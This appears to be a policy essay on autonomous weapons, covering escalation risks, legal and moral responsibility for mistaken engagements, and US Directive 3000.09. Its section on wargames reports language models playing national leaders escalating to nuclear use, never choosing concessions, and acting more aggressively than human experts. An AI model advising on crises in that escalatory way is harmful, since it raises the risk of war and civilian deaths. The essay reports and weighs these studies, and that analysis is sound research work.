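The players also changed how much autonomy they gave their systems to signal resolve. A government that lets its weapons fire automatically gives up some of its ability to back down, which can make its threats more believable. But if both governments do this, they remove the pause for human confirmation just when the risk of a mistaken shot is highest. The rival may also miss the signal, because it can't see from outside which mode a gun is in and may learn that the weapons are on automatic only when they fire.

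RAND's researchers also concluded that crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones. They don't explain why in their summary of findings, but one plausible reason is that an attacker can expect a stronger response for killing a crew than for sinking a drone. This would fit the change Wong saw after the first deaths. Uncrewed forces might then make the first shots more likely, because those shots seem less risky.

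The game is poor evidence of how likely such escalation is, because its designers decided how the imaginary weapons behaved and players tend to act when real leaders might wait.

### Language models in charge of imaginary countries

Researchers have also run text-based crisis games in which large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots, play national leaders and choose each country's strategy. Automatic weapons such as the Phalanx gun use very different software, so the models' choices don't show how two automatic defences would react to each other. The games are relevant here mainly because governments may ask such models for advice during the pause in which a person is supposed to check the decision.

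*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) is an early and much-cited wargame study. In each run, one model played eight imaginary countries for 14 turns, each representing a day. The countries chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models, all now old, ten times in each of three scenarios, and none showed a statistically significant de-escalation. In the neutral scenario, which began without any attack, GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons, while GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 occasionally did. A version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training chose a nuclear action about 7% of the time.

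The paper's main measure, an escalation score, is harder to interpret. It gives 4 points for posturing, 12 for non-violent escalation, 28 for violence and 60 for a nuclear action, so 15 acts of posturing count as much as one nuclear action. In the neutral scenario, GPT-4 averaged 9.8 points without any violence. Llama 2, which took far fewer actions overall, averaged only 4.4 even though it sometimes used nuclear weapons. Rivera and colleagues call the work a proof of concept and warn that the results depend on how they worded the instructions.

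Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) used newer models and a more demanding game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed rivals in 21 games. On each turn, both leaders announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the stated intention. At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games. In about 650 moves, no model chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a minor one to complete surrender.

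Three games reached all-out nuclear war, but a model deliberately chose it in only one. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose a lower step on the escalation ladder and a simulated accident raised it to that level. Payne had designed the accidents to occasionally replace a leader's choice with a more aggressive one. Only that leader knew about the accident, and the rival saw an ordinary attack. This is the same problem as in the two-ship example, where the side under attack can't tell a fault from a decision. Accidents occurred in 86% of games, but Payne set their frequency himself, so the games can't be used to estimate how often real accidents would happen.

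Deadlines also seemed to matter. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. That would be worrying in a model advising officers who have seconds to decide, but a deadline in a text game is a turn number and doesn't give the model less time to think. The games with deadlines also had different storylines, and Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the storyline.

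*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes games that went differently. Models played two nuclear-armed states in a border dispute and could set their own goals and write their own moves instead of choosing from a menu. They found ways to avoid war, even after the designers gave one side extra tactical nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons were used only when the designers instructed that side to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson suspect that escalation comes more from a game's objectives than from the model's disposition, but they ran each version only a few times and say they can't settle the question.

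The disagreement is a reason not to treat Payne's 95% as a property of language models in general. It is also unclear how much these models reason about the specific situation they are given. League and Dawson ran Napoleonic games in which France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened earlier in the game. A model trained on many texts about Cold War strategy may similarly repeat arguments from those texts about limited nuclear strikes. More runs of the same model would not correct this, because every run has the same bias.

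Fewer studies compare language models with people. Payne cites an experiment by Max Lamparth and colleagues (2024) in which language models acted significantly more aggressively than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. If that holds for current models, an officer who asks one whether to return fire could be worse off than an officer who waits.

### When automatic defence could calm a crisis

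Automatic defences could also make war less likely by reducing the fear of a surprise attack, which gives a government a reason to strike first. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a country has 100 aircraft and a surprise missile attack would destroy 80 of them. Its leaders may feel that they have to act on the first warning. If defences that fired without human confirmation stopped nine in ten of the missiles, and losses fell in proportion, the country would lose only eight aircraft. Its leaders would then have time to find out what had happened before deciding whether to go to war.

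This argument holds only if the defence fires solely at incoming objects. A false alarm then wastes interceptors, but nothing lands on the other side, so its systems have nothing to respond to. In the model, the chance of a false trigger would still be 7% a year, but the chance that it started an exchange would be close to zero. The argument fails for a system that also fires back at the launcher, or for a drone that seeks out and attacks enemy radars.

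Even a purely defensive system can shoot down a crewed aircraft by mistake if its missiles have enough range, as Patriot did twice in 2003. If a battery shot down a rival's aircraft during a crisis, the rival's government might treat it as an attack. The argument for automatic defence is much stronger when the system has a short range or fires only at targets too fast to be crewed aircraft.

A more basic objection is that a good defence also protects a country that attacks first. The attacker could destroy most of its rival's missiles and count on its defences to stop the rest. Laird argues that Russia already sees American precision weapons, backed by missile defences, as a threat to its nuclear forces. The objection matters little for a gun that protects one ship, but it is serious for a national shield such as Golden Dome, which could make its owner feel safer while putting more pressure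 on its rival to strike early.

### Nuclear weapons

On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the warning centre, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, and ground radars had not confirmed the launches. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had apparently triggered the warning. Petrov had no authority to launch anything, and officers above him might also have doubted the alarm, so it's too much to say he alone prevented a war. But he used his knowledge of how an enemy would behave, which the system's criteria did not include.

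The Soviet Union also authorised a form of nuclear retaliation in advance. By most published accounts, its Perimeter system, which entered service in the mid-1980s, worked only after leaders activated it in a crisis. If its sensors then detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and it lost contact with the high command, authority passed to a few officers in a bunker, who could launch rockets that broadcast firing orders to the surviving missiles. Accounts differ on whether the system could also work without those officers.

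Perimeter complicates the case against advance authorisation, because leaders who knew that retaliation would follow even if they were dead had less reason to launch on an uncertain warning like the one Petrov received. Perimeter also required actual explosions before firing, a much stricter condition than a satellite alarm. But it was a means of attack, so a mistake could have killed millions. The Soviet Union also kept it secret, so it could hardly deter anyone.

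In May 2024 a US State Department official, Paul Dean, asked China and Russia to declare that only humans would decide whether to use nuclear weapons, according to Asia Financial's *US Asks China to Declare AI Will Never Control Its Nuclear Arms*. That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This was a political statement, not a treaty, and did not cover conventional weapons.

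A conventional exchange could still lead to a nuclear one. Laird imagines a war in the Baltic region around 2030 in which NATO sends swarms of autonomous weapons against Russian air defences and command posts in Kaliningrad. NATO would intend only to defeat an invasion, but Russia might think the attack was aimed at its nuclear forces and use them before losing them. Humans would make every nuclear decision, as the 2024 statement requires, but the automated weapons would have put them under pressure.

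The two governments returned to the subject in September 2026, when Xi met President Trump in Washington. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* quotes the Chinese account as affirming that "AI must be kept under human control". This is similar to the 2024 statement but broader and vaguer. According to the American account, the two countries agreed to hold a dialogue on "super intelligence" and set up a channel for reporting incidents. Neither measure includes enforcement or verification. The channel could help a government explain an accident if the other side's weapons had not already responded.

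After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions". TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how this would work. It could mean that a person must approve every shot, which would rule out Phalanx's automatic mode, or only that a sailor must have switched that mode on, perhaps hours earlier. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai had already asked for a shared definition of "meaningful human control", according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, to stop the two countries from using the same words to justify different levels of autonomy.

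## Who is responsible for a wrong engagement

When a weapon fires without confirmation and kills the wrong people, a court has to judge decisions that people made hours or years before the shot. The rules come mainly from the law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law. Many appear in the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. The United States has not joined the treaty but accepts many of its rules as customary law. These rules bind people, so a captain who switches a gun to automatic keeps all the legal duties they had before.

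### Judging an attack before the target appears

The rule of distinction requires armed forces to tell military targets from civilians, and in cases of doubt they must presume that a person is a civilian. A captain who authorises fire in advance has to apply this test to a description, judging whether the objects that fit it will be military. The law sets no minimum probability, but a firing threshold below 50% is hard to reconcile with the presumption because the ship would fire at some tracks that are probably harmless.

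Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the anticipated military advantage. This is harder to judge when the attack is authorised in advance, because the harm depends on where the weapon finds its target. Destroying an army truck may be lawful on an empty road but not beside a bus queue. A commander who sends a drone to search for trucks must therefore choose an area where trucks are unlikely to be near civilians, or give the drone some way of detecting civilians.

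According to a post on Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, a weapon's use only has to be lawful given what is known when people deploy it, and the test is whether a reasonable commander would have deployed it. The commander therefore does not have to foresee every situation. That is fair for the original decision, but attackers also have duties afterwards. They must take feasible precautions, such as verifying targets, and must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm to civilians would be excessive.

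The duty to cancel an attack when a problem becomes apparent depends on someone watching for problems. A ship's captain can meet it by switching an automatic gun back to manual when a fact that justified the permission to fire changes, such as when a ceasefire begins, closed airspace reopens or the radar develops a fault. Listing those facts in the order would help the next officer on watch, who may not know why the captain gave it. The commander of a drone without a radio link cannot cancel the attack after launch, so the flight has to be short enough for the original judgement to stay valid. If the drone could have kept a link, a court might also ask whether keeping it was a feasible precaution.

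The protocol also requires the state to review each new weapon and check whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. This review takes place long before a captain chooses the settings for an engagement. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, Schmitt (2013) objected that a Human Rights Watch report against "killer robots" blurred the difference between weapons that are unlawful in themselves and unlawful uses of lawful weapons. For example, a review might clear a drone that searches for trucks, but its commander could still break the law by sending it into a town. Learned classifiers complicate this division of labour, because retraining can change what the weapon attacks after the review.

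### One wrong engagement and five candidates

Suppose a frigate is guarding a strait during a war. At 06:00 the captain authorises its missiles to fire without confirmation until noon at anything that flies towards the ship from the north faster than 150 metres a second and does not answer an identification challenge. The northern sector is closed to civil aircraft. In tests the system wrongly engaged 1 in 10,000 harmless tracks. At 10:40 a business jet with a failed transponder enters the sector to avoid a thunderstorm. The system announces an engagement, and the operator has six seconds to stop it. He sees nothing that contradicts the system's identification of the jet as a target and lets the engagement continue, and all ten people on the jet die.

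To convict anyone of a war crime, a prosecutor has to prove a guilty state of mind. Proving that someone's action contributed to the deaths is not enough, as Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) explains. According to the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, the usual test is whether the accused acted intentionally or recklessly. Her *War Torts* (2016) quotes a commentary by the International Committee of the Red Cross that describes recklessness as accepting the possibility of a result without being certain of it. Ordinary negligence does not meet this test.

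| Change to the facts | Who could be liable |
|---|---|
| The captain knew that evacuation flights would cross the sector | The captain, for recklessness |
| The operator recognised the jet and let the missile fly | The operator, for intent |
| The approving official hid tests in which the system fired at small aircraft | The official, for recklessly contributing |
| The maker concealed a known fault | The maker, if a court would hear the case |
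| The navy had never closed the sector | The state, for failing to take precautions |

Without such changes, the captain has a good defence. He knew the test result, so on a literal reading of the commentary he accepted the possibility of killing civilians. But an artillery officer knows that shells can land in the wrong place, so the size of the risk and the reasons for taking it must matter. The captain limited the risk by authorising the system for only six hours in a closed sector. If he had left it on for a month in open airspace with 1,000 harmless tracks a day, he should have expected about three wrong engagements, with a 95% chance of at least one. That would come close to meeting even the stricter standard of the International Criminal Court, under which a person intends a result if he knows it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". A measured error rate can therefore make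 guilt easier to prove.

Prosecutors might also rely on command responsibility, under which superiors answer for crimes by subordinates whom they effectively control. The superior must have known or had reason to know of the crimes, and failed to prevent or punish them. Crootof argues that this does not fit a machine, which cannot commit a crime or suffer punishment and may act too fast for anyone to stop it. An international tribunal has also held that a commander has "reason to know" only after receiving information alarming enough to justify further inquiry. Crootof repeats Human Rights Watch's question of whether one robot's unlawful act would put commanders on notice about every robot with the same programming. It probably should, because identical software can repeat the same mistake.

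The operator could have stopped the engagement, but he had six seconds and no reason to doubt the label, so he was not reckless. He may face a greater risk of punishment from his own navy, since armed forces can discipline people for negligence and American military law makes some negligent killings a crime.

Crootof discusses a proposal by the military lawyer Geoffrey Corn to hold responsible the officials who approve a system, who are further removed from its use. Under this "procurement responsibility", they would answer for objectively foreseeable failures of the review process. She thinks this and similar proposals would in effect make negligence a crime. She objects that lethal accidents are so common in war that every commander would become a war criminal, and that prosecutors would then bring cases for political reasons or not at all. The objection is weaker against Corn's proposal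 than against a general rule criminalising negligence, because an official reviewing a weapon has months to decide and is not under fire.

In the United States, the maker has a strong defence. Under the Supreme Court's 1988 decision in *Boyle v. United Technologies*, a military contractor is generally not liable for a design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the contractor warned of dangers it knew about and the government did not. It is less clear how this test applies to a learned classifier, because the government may have specified only an error rate, and a system that kills ten people by mistake can still meet it. A court might dismiss a family's suit before reaching that question. After the *Vincennes* shootdown, relatives sued the US government and companies that had helped build Aegis. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal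 appeals court dismissed both claims because the deaths arose from combat.

A state owes reparation if an act is attributable to it and breaches its obligations, generally without proof that any individual was guilty. Crootof would attribute a weapon's actions to the state that fields it, whether the weapon is more like a gun or a soldier. But there must still be a breach, and a court that thinks the precautions were adequate may treat the attack as a reasonable mistake and therefore lawful. In a second article, Crootof (2022) calls this a gap built into the law of armed conflict, since nobody is liable for lawful but unintended harm, however many civilians die. Even where there is a breach, international courts usually need the state's consent to hear a case, and national courts usually give foreign states immunity.

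### The argument for a responsibility gap

Human Rights Watch (2015) concluded that neither criminal nor civil law guarantees adequate accountability for fully autonomous weapons. Some philosophers make the stronger claim that there is a responsibility gap, meaning that for some harms done by autonomous systems it would be unfair to hold any person responsible, whatever the law said. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued this about learning machines in general:

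1. It is fair to hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it.
2. The makers and operators of a learning machine cannot predict its behaviour, so they lack that control.
3. It is therefore unfair to hold them responsible for what it does.

One of Matthias's examples is a lift that learns traffic patterns in an office building and leaves an executive stuck on the 34th floor for half an hour. The manufacturer could not have foreseen this, because the lift had changed its own settings since it was installed. Matthias thinks giving up such machines is unrealistic, so society has to deal with the gap in responsibility. He also dismisses statistics as an answer, because knowing that 97% of lifts run close to their best performance does not, he says, guarantee against errors by any one of them.

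Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied similar reasoning to war. He imagined an aircraft with sophisticated artificial intelligence that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender, for reasons of its own. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A weapon is permissible only if someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths it typically causes.
2. The programmers cannot, because they neither control nor predict what an autonomous machine chooses.
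3. The commander cannot, because his orders do not determine its choices.
4. The machine cannot, because it cannot suffer and so nobody can punish it.
5. It is therefore wrong to use such weapons.

Robert Sparrow uses "responsible" to mean morally and legally responsible. He compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who have enough autonomy to act outside their commanders' control but not enough to answer for what they do.

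Neither argument applies to a gun like Phalanx, which does not learn. Sparrow compares existing autonomous weapons to long-range artillery, where the officer who gives the order remains responsible if a shell goes astray. A drone with a learned classifier that stays fixed after training is an intermediate case, because engineers can measure its error rate before launch. The argument is strongest for weapons that keep learning in service. Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro (2026) write in *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military* that it does not seem logical to hold a weapon responsible. That supports only Sparrow's fourth premise, because the people around the weapon may still be responsible.

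### Three replies

Schmitt denies the third premise. He argues that a commander who does not control a particular engagement is still accountable for deciding to use the weapon. The frigate's captain would have to explain why he chose that sector, that speed and six hours. Sparrow worries that this would punish officers for choices they did not make, but the captain would be answering for those choices, which were his own.

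The case is harder if the captain's choice to give permission was reasonable, because he can then justify it and nobody deserves blame. Whether this satisfies Sparrow's first premise depends on whether being responsible means having to explain a death or deserving punishment for it. Sparrow says that grieving relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and what their reasons were. The captain could tell the families of the jet's passengers why he gave permission, but not why those ten people were killed in particular, since he had no reason for killing them.

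Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, attack the argument in two places. They first deny that near-autonomy excuses commanders, using the child-soldier example against Sparrow. Joseph Kony, whose Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children in central Africa, is plainly responsible for the killings those children carried out. Simpson and Müller therefore reject the third premise, as Schmitt does.

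Simpson and Müller also reject the first premise, because engineers already build things that sometimes kill without anyone being to blame. If a bridge meets a sensible standard and collapses in a once-in-300-years flood, the deaths may be nobody's fault, because making it strong enough for every flood would have wasted money needed elsewhere. They call the required reliability the tolerance level. For weapons, public authorities would have to set this level, engineers would have to meet it, and commanders would have to stay within the approved conditions of use. Anyone who failed in these duties would be to blame for the resulting deaths, but some deaths could occur even if everyone did their job.

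They accept that the passengers on a jet never agreed to such a risk, and they think it would be unfair to save many people by putting a few in greater danger. Suppose that 20 million people each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of death, so that 40 are likely to die. It would be objectionable to cut the expected deaths to 11 by making one million of those people five times as likely to die. But a policy that removed the risk for half the population and halved it for the other half would be acceptable, and they think autonomous weapons could work this way. The army that uses them loses fewer soldiers, and enemy civilians are safer than they would be if human soldiers did the fighting. Using the weapons is permissible only if those civilians are in fact safer and the risk to them is as low as technology allows.

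Matthias rejects statistics as an answer to who is responsible, while Simpson and Müller make permission to use a weapon depend on them. Simpson and Müller's position is more reasonable for weapons with known error rates, since people accept statistical risks from drugs and bridges. But armed forces rarely have good enough data to show that an autonomous weapon is safer for civilians than soldiers would be. The comparison also has to be with soldiers doing the same job, so evidence that a gun stops missiles better than a tired crew does not show how safely a drone would search a town.

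Crootof accepts that criminal law leaves a gap and says that nobody should go to prison when nobody acted wilfully. She denies that this makes the weapons impermissible, because a state can be accountable even when no individual is to blame. She proposes a category of "war torts", serious violations of the law of armed conflict for which a state must compensate the victims. A tort is a civil wrong, such as causing a car accident, for which the person liable pays damages without being treated as a criminal. Crootof argues for strict liability, under which the state would pay without anyone having to prove that it was careless.

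This would help the families of the people on the jet more than a failed prosecution would, if the rule also covered reasonable mistakes. It might also make governments more careful, but perhaps not by much. The United States paid $61.8 million over the Iran Air shootdown. A navy that cared only about money would weigh that sum against the $1 billion ship it could lose by not firing at a real threat. By the threshold formula, it would fire at anything more than about 6% likely to be hostile. Compensation therefore cannot replace a rule about how certain a crew must be. It also doesn't give victims the satisfaction of seeing a guilty person condemned, which is one of the things Human Rights Watch wants from punishment. That is a reason to prosecute, but only when someone is guilty.

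### Killed by a rule

Some people would object to these systems even if responsibility were clear. They say that a person's death should follow from a human decision about that person, and that killing someone because he matches a rule treats him as an object.

In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow defends a version of this objection but concedes that its strongest form works only if the robot itself is the killer. If the weapon is only the means by which a commander kills, whether it shows disrespect depends largely on convention. He thinks this is still enough to justify a ban. A reply, *Robots and Respect* (2016), argues that there is no real distinction between autonomous weapons and accepted ones. Artillery gunners often never see the individual people they kill either.

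Another reply is that critics compare machines with an idealised soldier. *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025) answers opponents who had accused its author of being too optimistic about technology, and disputes their views on the human/machine comparison and on "humanity" in war. An operator who has five seconds to approve a symbol on a radar screen hardly considers the person behind it. This reply is strong against the claim that any human confirmation protects dignity, but weaker against the idea that a soldier facing someone with his hands up should be able to show mercy. The dignity objection does not apply to a gun that fires at missiles with nobody on board, and matters most for drones that hunt people.

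### Who took the blame for two airliners

In practice, an institution may find someone to blame, even though the gap argument assumes that nobody will be responsible. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people assign responsibility to a human who had little control over an automated system. EPIC, a professional organisation for ethnographers, explains that a moral crumple zone protects the technology by letting the blame fall on its nearest operator, whereas a car's crumple zone protects the driver.

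Crootof takes an example from Elish's work, Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. The aircraft had stalled aerodynamically, but the stall alarm stopped when the stall became too severe for it to measure. When the pilot began to correct the stall, the alarm sounded again, which made the correction seem like a mistake. An operator with six seconds to veto a missile could likewise be blamed for a label he could not check.

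Responsibility for shooting down Iran Air flight 655 and Ukraine International Airlines flight 752 was disputed for years. It should have been easier to establish than if a machine had made the decision, because people decided to fire in both cases.

The United States offered compensation to the families of the Iran Air victims within days of the shootdown in July 1988. Iran sued at the International Court of Justice the following year, and the United States contested the court's jurisdiction. The two governments settled in 1996 for $61.8 million. According to Crootof, the United States never admitted fault, and the Navy never publicly punished anyone. She thinks governments object less to paying than to accepting moral blame, especially when their accusers call the act a crime or a massacre. The early offer of compensation supports her view, although the settlement took nearly eight years.

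Iranian forces shot down flight 752 in January 2020. Iran admitted this three days later and offered $150,000 for each victim. In April 2023 an Iranian military court sentenced the commander of the missile launcher to 13 years in prison and nine other people to between one and three years. An association of victims' families dismissed the trial as a sham. The heaviest sentence went to the man closest to the launch, which partly fits Elish's pattern. The fit is only partial because he had control over the missile and, by Iran's account, fired without permission. But others kept the airport open and designed a procedure that depended on a radio link.

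By contrast, a Canadian judge in Ontario ruled in 2021 that the same attack was probably intentional and an act of terrorism, and later awarded 107 million Canadian dollars to the families of six victims. Iran did not defend the case, so nobody tested the evidence against Iran's account. Canada's own forensic team found no evidence that the shootdown was premeditated.

Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and the United Kingdom took Iran to the International Court of Justice in July 2023 under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on crimes against civil aviation. They accuse Iran of failing to prevent the 2020 shootdown, which killed 176 people, and failing to prosecute it properly. The convention covers attacks that are unlawful and intentional, which would be an obstacle if a system had fired at an airliner by itself. The four countries also brought a case before the council of the International Civil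 Aviation Organization, a UN agency, under a treaty that bars the use of weapons against civil aircraft in flight. The council decided in March 2025 that it could hear the case, and Iran appealed that decision to the International Court of Justice the next month.

### What better records could settle

In *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, Annett and Giordano (2025) propose that military AI systems keep a continuous archive of what they did, how they reached their decisions and what their operators entered. Annett and Giordano, who work at the US National Defense University but write in a personal capacity, would also require a human to approve each engagement. The archive would be at least as useful for systems that fire without this approval, because investigators would have no one to ask why a particular shot seemed right.

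In the frigate case, investigators would need to know the conditions for firing, who set them, which test results and intelligence that person had seen, and when the permission was due to end. A recording of the operator's screen would show whether he had a real chance to stop the missile in six seconds, which could protect him from unfair blame. With this evidence, a court could usually decide whether anyone was reckless, whether the maker met the specification, and which state was responsible.

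The law now gives commanders little incentive to collect evidence about a system's errors. If liability depends on having received alarming information, an officer who never asks for the error rate is legally safer than one who does. Governments could correct this by requiring whoever authorises automatic fire to sign a statement of the error rate, the conditions in which testers measured it and any earlier wrong engagements by the same software.

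A duty to investigate every wrong engagement, not only suspected crimes, would also help, especially if the investigators did not belong to the force that fired. Iran investigated its own shootdown of flight 752, and the other countries involved did not trust the result. But states are reluctant to show outsiders a weapon's settings during a war, so an independent investigator might have to work in secret and publish only the conclusions.

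Even with a complete record, investigators may not be able to tell why a learned classifier gave the jet a high score. Nor could they use it to determine how many wrong engagements a navy may accept to save a ship, or whether the families deserve compensation when nobody was careless. A named authoriser can also become a scapegoat. If the captain must sign the order but his superiors give him no practical choice about using automatic fire, his signature protects them from blame, as the operator's veto once protected the captain.

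## What US rules permit

US officials must approve a weapon before a captain can authorise it to fire automatically. They do this mainly under Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The directive does not ban any class of autonomous weapon. It sets a standard for all of them and requires senior officials to approve some, while the others go through only the ordinary checks. Because the directive is the Pentagon's own policy, the Pentagon can rewrite it without a vote in Congress.

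### The standard of human judgement

A U.S. Department of Defense directive requires weapons with autonomous functions to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of ...". It doesn't define "appropriate" or require the judgement to concern a particular shot or come from the person at the console. A captain who decides at 06:00 which sector, target speed and hours to authorise has exercised judgement, so a weapon that fires at 10:40 without confirmation can meet the standard.

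The directive's vague standard lets officials demand more of a drone that hunts trucks near a town than of Phalanx. A single fixed rule would either be strict enough for the drone and forbid Phalanx's automatic mode, or allow that mode and permit almost anything the drone might do. But because the directive gives no test of what is appropriate, outsiders can hardly ever show that officials judged wrongly.

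Some of the detailed requirements are easier to check. Testers must try a weapon against an enemy who adapts and uses countermeasures, which they can't do by replaying old civil flights. The controls must also make clear to trained operators which actions are theirs and which are the system's. The Patriot batteries of 2003 would probably have failed this requirement, since an officer who meant only to ready the launchers triggered a launch.

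The directive also requires designers to minimise failures, but its glossary defines minimising them as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". This is sensible, because the lowest possible risk would require never firing, which would protect nobody. However, the directive gives no acceptable rate, so officials could comply by approving a weapon that wrongly engages 1 harmless track in 1,000 or by insisting on 1 in a million.

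Mines are outside the directive altogether, although a mine also attacks whatever sets it off without anyone confirming the target.

### Approval by senior officials

An autonomous weapon that is not exempt needs approval before formal development and again before it enters service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions. The under secretary for research joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them for the second.

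At the first review, the officials look at the design and the test plans. They must verify that the design and intended use account for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that lawyers have completed a preliminary review. At the second, they look at the results and check whether tests reflected realistic conditions and whether operators have adequate training. A working group prepares the papers, but Horowitz told Breaking Defense in 2023 that the senior reviewers make the decision.

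A weapon that has both a semi-autonomous and an autonomous mode needs this approval even if its crews plan to use only the semi-autonomous mode. Commanders in the field also need specific approval to use or modify an exempt weapon in a way that takes it outside the exemptions. For example, if US forces had approval to use the Altius drone only with an operator choosing each target, a unit could not let the drone choose targets without specific approval, even if that took only a change of settings.

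An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from what officials approved. The directive doesn't specify how much retraining of a classifier is substantial. Suppose engineers retrain one every month, and each round changes its answer for a random 2% of objects. After a year, the classifier will have changed its answer at least once for about 1 − 0.98¹², or 22%, of objects. The standard for comparison is the version that officials approved, so a careful reviewer should catch this, but one who compares each version only with the previous month's would miss it.

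### Defences that are exempt

The main exemption covers operator-supervised weapons that defend a crewed platform, such as a ship or vehicle, or an installation with people in it. They must be for local defence against time-critical or saturation attacks and may select only "materiel" targets, meaning equipment. The weapon can be located away from the installation it protects if a network connects them. Exempt weapons still need testing and a legal review and must meet the standard of human judgement. Officials must record why the exemption applies, both before development and before fielding.

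Semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode are exempt too. The Pentagon has disclosed little about which weapons have gone through the senior review, so the table shows how the directive's text would apply to the kinds of weapon already described.

| Weapon and use | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Phalanx in automatic mode, defending a crewed ship against missiles | No | Supervised local defence against a time-critical attack |
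| Patriot in automatic mode, defending a base against missiles | No | The same exemption, for an installation with people in it |
| Aegis in auto-special, firing at aircraft far from the ship | Unclear | The text doesn't say how far "local" defence extends |
| Active protection on a crewed tank | Probably not | The crew can switch it off but cannot stop a single shot |
| A drone that follows a truck its pilot has approved | No | Semi-autonomous, if it has no autonomous mode |
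| The same drone with a mode in which it chooses trucks itself | Yes | Having the mode is enough |
| A Harpy-type drone that searches for radars | Yes | It attacks, and nobody supervises it |
| A turret that selects people approaching a base | Yes | People are not materiel |
| An interceptor in orbit that fires without confirmation | Probably | It would defend a whole country, which is more than an installation |

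The exemption fits the strongest cases for automatic fire, but its limits are poorly defined. Airliners and fighters are equipment with people inside, and the text does not make clear whether a defence that selects aircraft selects only materiel. All five mistaken firings that investigators examined were at manned aircraft. The directive also does not define "time-critical", so a subsonic missile that would give the crew 83 seconds to decide may or may not qualify.

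The directive is weakest on supervision. It requires that an operator be able to stop engagements before the damage becomes unacceptable, but it sets no minimum time for a veto and no minimum rate at which supervisors must catch mistakes in tests. A system with a working override could meet the definition even if its operators behaved like the students in Skitka's study, who followed about two-thirds of their automated aid's wrong instructions.

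Another exemption covers supervised weapons that defend drones and uncrewed vessels. It does not require a time-critical or saturation attack, so the condition is looser than for a crewed ship. By the logic of the firing threshold, the condition should be stricter, because failing to stop an attack would lose only equipment, while firing at the wrong target may still kill people.

The deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. US law requires the secretary to notify the defence committees in Congress of any waiver under the directive within 30 days, giving the reasons, a description of the weapon and the length of the waiver. The committees may therefore learn of a waiver only after forces have used the weapon. The requirement does not cover exempt weapons, which need no waiver.

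### An update that was due in September

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It gives the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and requires a review every year after that. The deadline was 3 September, but no updated directive seems to have become public by early December. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or updated the directive without releasing it. The 2023 version is therefore the latest public one.

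The memorandum gives only a rough idea of what the update will contain. It calls for AI systems to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and take corrective action as needed. An automatic gun meets that definition if a sailor watches it and can override it, even if the sailor doesn't confirm any shot. The memorandum neither requires nor forbids human confirmation, although it accuses America's competitors of using AI with little regard for human oversight. It could lead to only minor edits, but the law firm Crowell & Moring wrote in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) that it could herald a major change in policy on autonomous warfare.

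Annual reviews would help the rules keep up with new software. They might also make reviewers' work harder, since a weapon can take years to develop and the rules might change between its first and second approvals. The memorandum also calls for a classified annex, so a published directive may not show everything the new policy allows.

### Does targeting software count as a weapon?

CSIS argues in a July paper that the update should cover more than the drone or missile that delivers the explosive. It wants the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike to count as a weapon system in its own right. Just Security argues that the existing definitions should be updated but not overhauled, and that their main problem is disagreement over what "autonomous weapons" means.

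CSIS has identified a weakness in the directive. If software proposes forty targets and an officer approves them all in a minute, the officer counts as having selected them under the directive, even though the software may have made the important judgement.

Counting the software as a weapon would subject it to the directive's requirements for testing and clear controls. But this alone would not trigger a senior review, because a semi-autonomous weapon with no autonomous mode is exempt. CSIS would also need to change the exemption, perhaps by limiting how many targets an officer may approve at once. If the definition were so broad that every program that merges radar tracks counted as a weapon system, reviewers could spend their time on map displays instead of on drones that select their own targets.

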